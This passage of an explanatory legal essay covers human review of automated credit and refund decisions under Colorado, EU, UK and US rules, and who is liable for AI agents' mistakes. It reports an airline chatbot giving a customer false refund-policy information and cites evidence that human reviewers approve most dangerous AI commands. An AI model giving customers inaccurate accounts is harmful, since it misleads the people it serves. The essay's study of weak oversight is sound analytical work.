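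The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, turned that review into a detailed exception flow:

| Part of the flow | August draft |
|---|---|
| Start | The applicant follows a link in the refusal notice, explains her objection and adds evidence |
| Receiver | A trained reviewer who, where feasible, didn't make the decision and doesn't work under whoever did |
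| While she waits | The firm suspends the decision where possible |
| Deadlines | 10 days to confirm the request, 45 days to answer it |
| End | The reviewer confirms or overrides the decision, with reasons specific to her evidence |
| Record | The reviewer's identity and training, times, evidence and a written justification |

Suspending the decision helps someone whose debt a bank is about to send to collectors, but not an applicant who needs a loan this week, for whom an answer after 45 days may be too late. The draft also bars automated decision software from assisting in the review, which removes one source of automation bias but slows each review.

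The department revised the draft on 6 October, so some of these details may have changed. The revision kept the January date, according to Crenshaw (2026) in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce. The attorney general had offered to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber objected that this promise wouldn't be binding and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. Privacy and consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules. The attorney general must adopt a final version by 1 January, which may leave lenders very little time to build the process.

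How specific the reasons must be is also unsettled. Under the August draft, "internal standards" would be too vague a reason for a refusal, but "credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough. If the lender's data contains a missed payment that belongs to someone else with the same name, "credit score" is a true reason, but the applicant can't find the mistake until she sees the entry itself. The draft would let her request her data, but only as a separate step. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, argues in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that people must be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate possible errors in them. This seems right, and it would also help lenders, since a reviewer can check a specific objection faster than a general complaint.

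### Oversight and records

The EU AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess a person's creditworthiness. Three of its articles correspond closely to the machinery around the refund agent:

- Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it.
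- Article 26 requires the firm that uses the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The firm must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other stand-alone uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The regulation also exempts most systems already in use on those dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that introduces a scoring system in November 2027 could run it for years without meeting these duties, although the GDPR would still apply. For systems built on language models, the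 exemption will depend largely on whether switching to a newer model counts as a significant change.

In Colorado, lenders must keep records showing compliance, including software versions where relevant, for at least three years after each decision. US federal credit rules already require lenders to keep most consumer applications, and the information used to assess them, for 25 months. A lender operating in several jurisdictions will probably adopt the longest period, but the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary.

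Guidance issued to American banks in 2011, known as SR 11-7, recommended "effective challenge", in which people with enough expertise and independence look for a model's weaknesses and can get them fixed. The newer guidance, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Monitaur, which sells AI governance software and so benefits if banks worry about that gap. If that is right, a bank's statistical credit-scoring model falls under the guidance, but an agent that reads the applicant's payslips and passes the figures to that model may not. A misread payslip can cause a wrong refusal as easily as a bad score can, so the bank should test both the agent and the model.

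Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which IMDA published in January 2026, covers such agents directly. It is voluntary and recommends limiting what an agent can do, requiring human approval at important points and checking that this oversight works. Unlike the SEC's market access rule for brokers, none of the binding rules discussed here requires hard limits on total losses.

### Do oversight duties excuse weak review?

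In 2022 the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty systems by making them look supervised. The evidence about reviewers supports his first conclusion. Anthropic's testers could refuse every dangerous command, but they approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

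EU data protection authorities stated in their 2018 guidelines that a firm can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, for example with a token reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Colorado's statute similarly requires a trained person who looks at the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". The Uber ruling shows that courts will apply such tests and that a firm may lose if it can't show what its reviewers did.

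This is a good answer to reviews as brief as Cigna's, but it is less convincing when a trained reviewer reads every file and still misses most of the errors. The legal tests cover the reviewer's authority, training and information, but none sets a minimum for how many errors the reviewer must catch, so a firm could meet them all without measuring it.

Even a detailed rule can require only a limited review. In one example from Colorado's August draft, a shop's software denies a customer a store credit card, and she asks for a review. The reviewer only has to confirm that the software worked as intended and that her credit score was below the cut-off. This review wouldn't reveal an error in the score itself, so the customer would have to find and correct any error herself.

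Green proposed that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to show that their form of oversight works. Firms could similarly test their reviewers with planted mistakes. The results would be better evidence of meaningful review than training certificates.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. He bought tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to that policy.

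In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, among other things, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded him CA$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. His screenshot of the conversation made it easy to prove what the chatbot had said.

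The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but the reasoning is conventional. A retailer would have trouble arguing that it isn't responsible for its refund agent's promises. The outcome could still depend on whether the customer acted on the promise, as Moffatt did by buying tickets. If the agent wrongly promises a customer a $30 goodwill credit after her purchase, she may have lost nothing by believing it, so she would probably need a different argument, such as breach of contract.

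Similarly, under Colorado's new law, using automated software for a covered decision doesn't excuse a firm from its other legal duties. In discrimination cases, the law divides fault between the firm that used the software and the developer, who is liable only if the firm used the product as intended. Neither can shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other by contract, but both can still buy insurance. In other cases, a retailer's claim against its software supplier depends mainly on their contract, which usually caps what the supplier will pay.

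The law is much less settled when an agent pays or buys something by mistake, though the right to recover an overpayment is fairly clear. If the refund agent sends $80 instead of $40, the retailer can generally reclaim the extra $40 as a mistaken payment, although that amount is rarely worth pursuing. The exception is when the customer has innocently spent the money in a way that would make repayment unfair.

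The law is harder to apply to purchases. American electronic-commerce law accepts that software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the deal. It also lets an individual cancel some mistakes she makes when dealing with a seller's software, but this rule doesn't clearly cover mistakes by her own agent. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 case in Singapore, trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate, and the platform cancelled the trades. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what that side's programmer knew when he wrote the program. This test is sensible for software that follows fixed instructions, but it may not work for an agent that chooses its own steps, because nobody may have foreseen the purchase.

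American payment rules protect consumers from unauthorised transfers, but usually not from transfers by someone they gave access to their account. Nobody has settled whether a shopping agent counts as such a person, or whether an agent acts without authority when it misreads a request for a "hand blender". A signed mandate wouldn't settle who bears the loss when the consumer approved the wrong purchase. In the EU, consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, which resolves many of these disputes without deciding who was at fault.

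### A $40 refund and a refused loan

The table compares what the law requires when an agent refuses a refund on the cracked blender and when it refuses a loan.

| Place | $40 refund | Loan |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Remedy for faulty goods; customer must be told she is dealing with AI unless it is obvious | Explanation and human review now; AI Act duties from December 2027 |
| UK | Full refund if she rejects faulty goods within 30 days | Notice, a chance to respond, human intervention |
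| California | Ordinary sales law | Federal notice of reasons; state rules only for data they don't exempt |
| Colorado | Ordinary sales law | Federal notice of reasons, with added details of the software, correction and human review |

For the refund, the law mostly determines the outcome. If the blender arrived cracked, the customer is entitled to a remedy whether a person, a rule or an agent reviewed her claim. The retailer can choose its own thresholds and queues as long as she gets that remedy. A refusal could be more serious if the agent also labelled her a fraudster and shared that label with other shops. The Austrian case, which involved a €10 phone contract, suggests that a decision can be significant even when the sum is small.

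Federal rules give an American lender 30 days from receiving a complete loan application to tell the applicant its decision, and she can get the specific reasons for a refusal. In Colorado, the lender can add the information the state requires to the federal notice instead of sending a second one. EU consumer credit rules that apply from 20 November 2026 go further than Article 22 in one respect. They let an applicant demand an explanation and a human review whenever automated processing played a part in assessing her creditworthiness, even if an employee made the final decision.

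A retailer that offers a store credit card can face both sets of duties. Suppose 300 people a day apply for the card, the software refuses 90, and nine of those ask for a review. If a proper review takes 40 minutes, the nine take six hours and cost $360 a day at $60 an hour. That is $40 each, eight times the cost of a refund review. With a 45-day limit, the retailer could lawfully have about 400 people waiting. It shouldn't send these cases to the refund desk, where reviewers have five minutes for each case and start from the agent's proposal.
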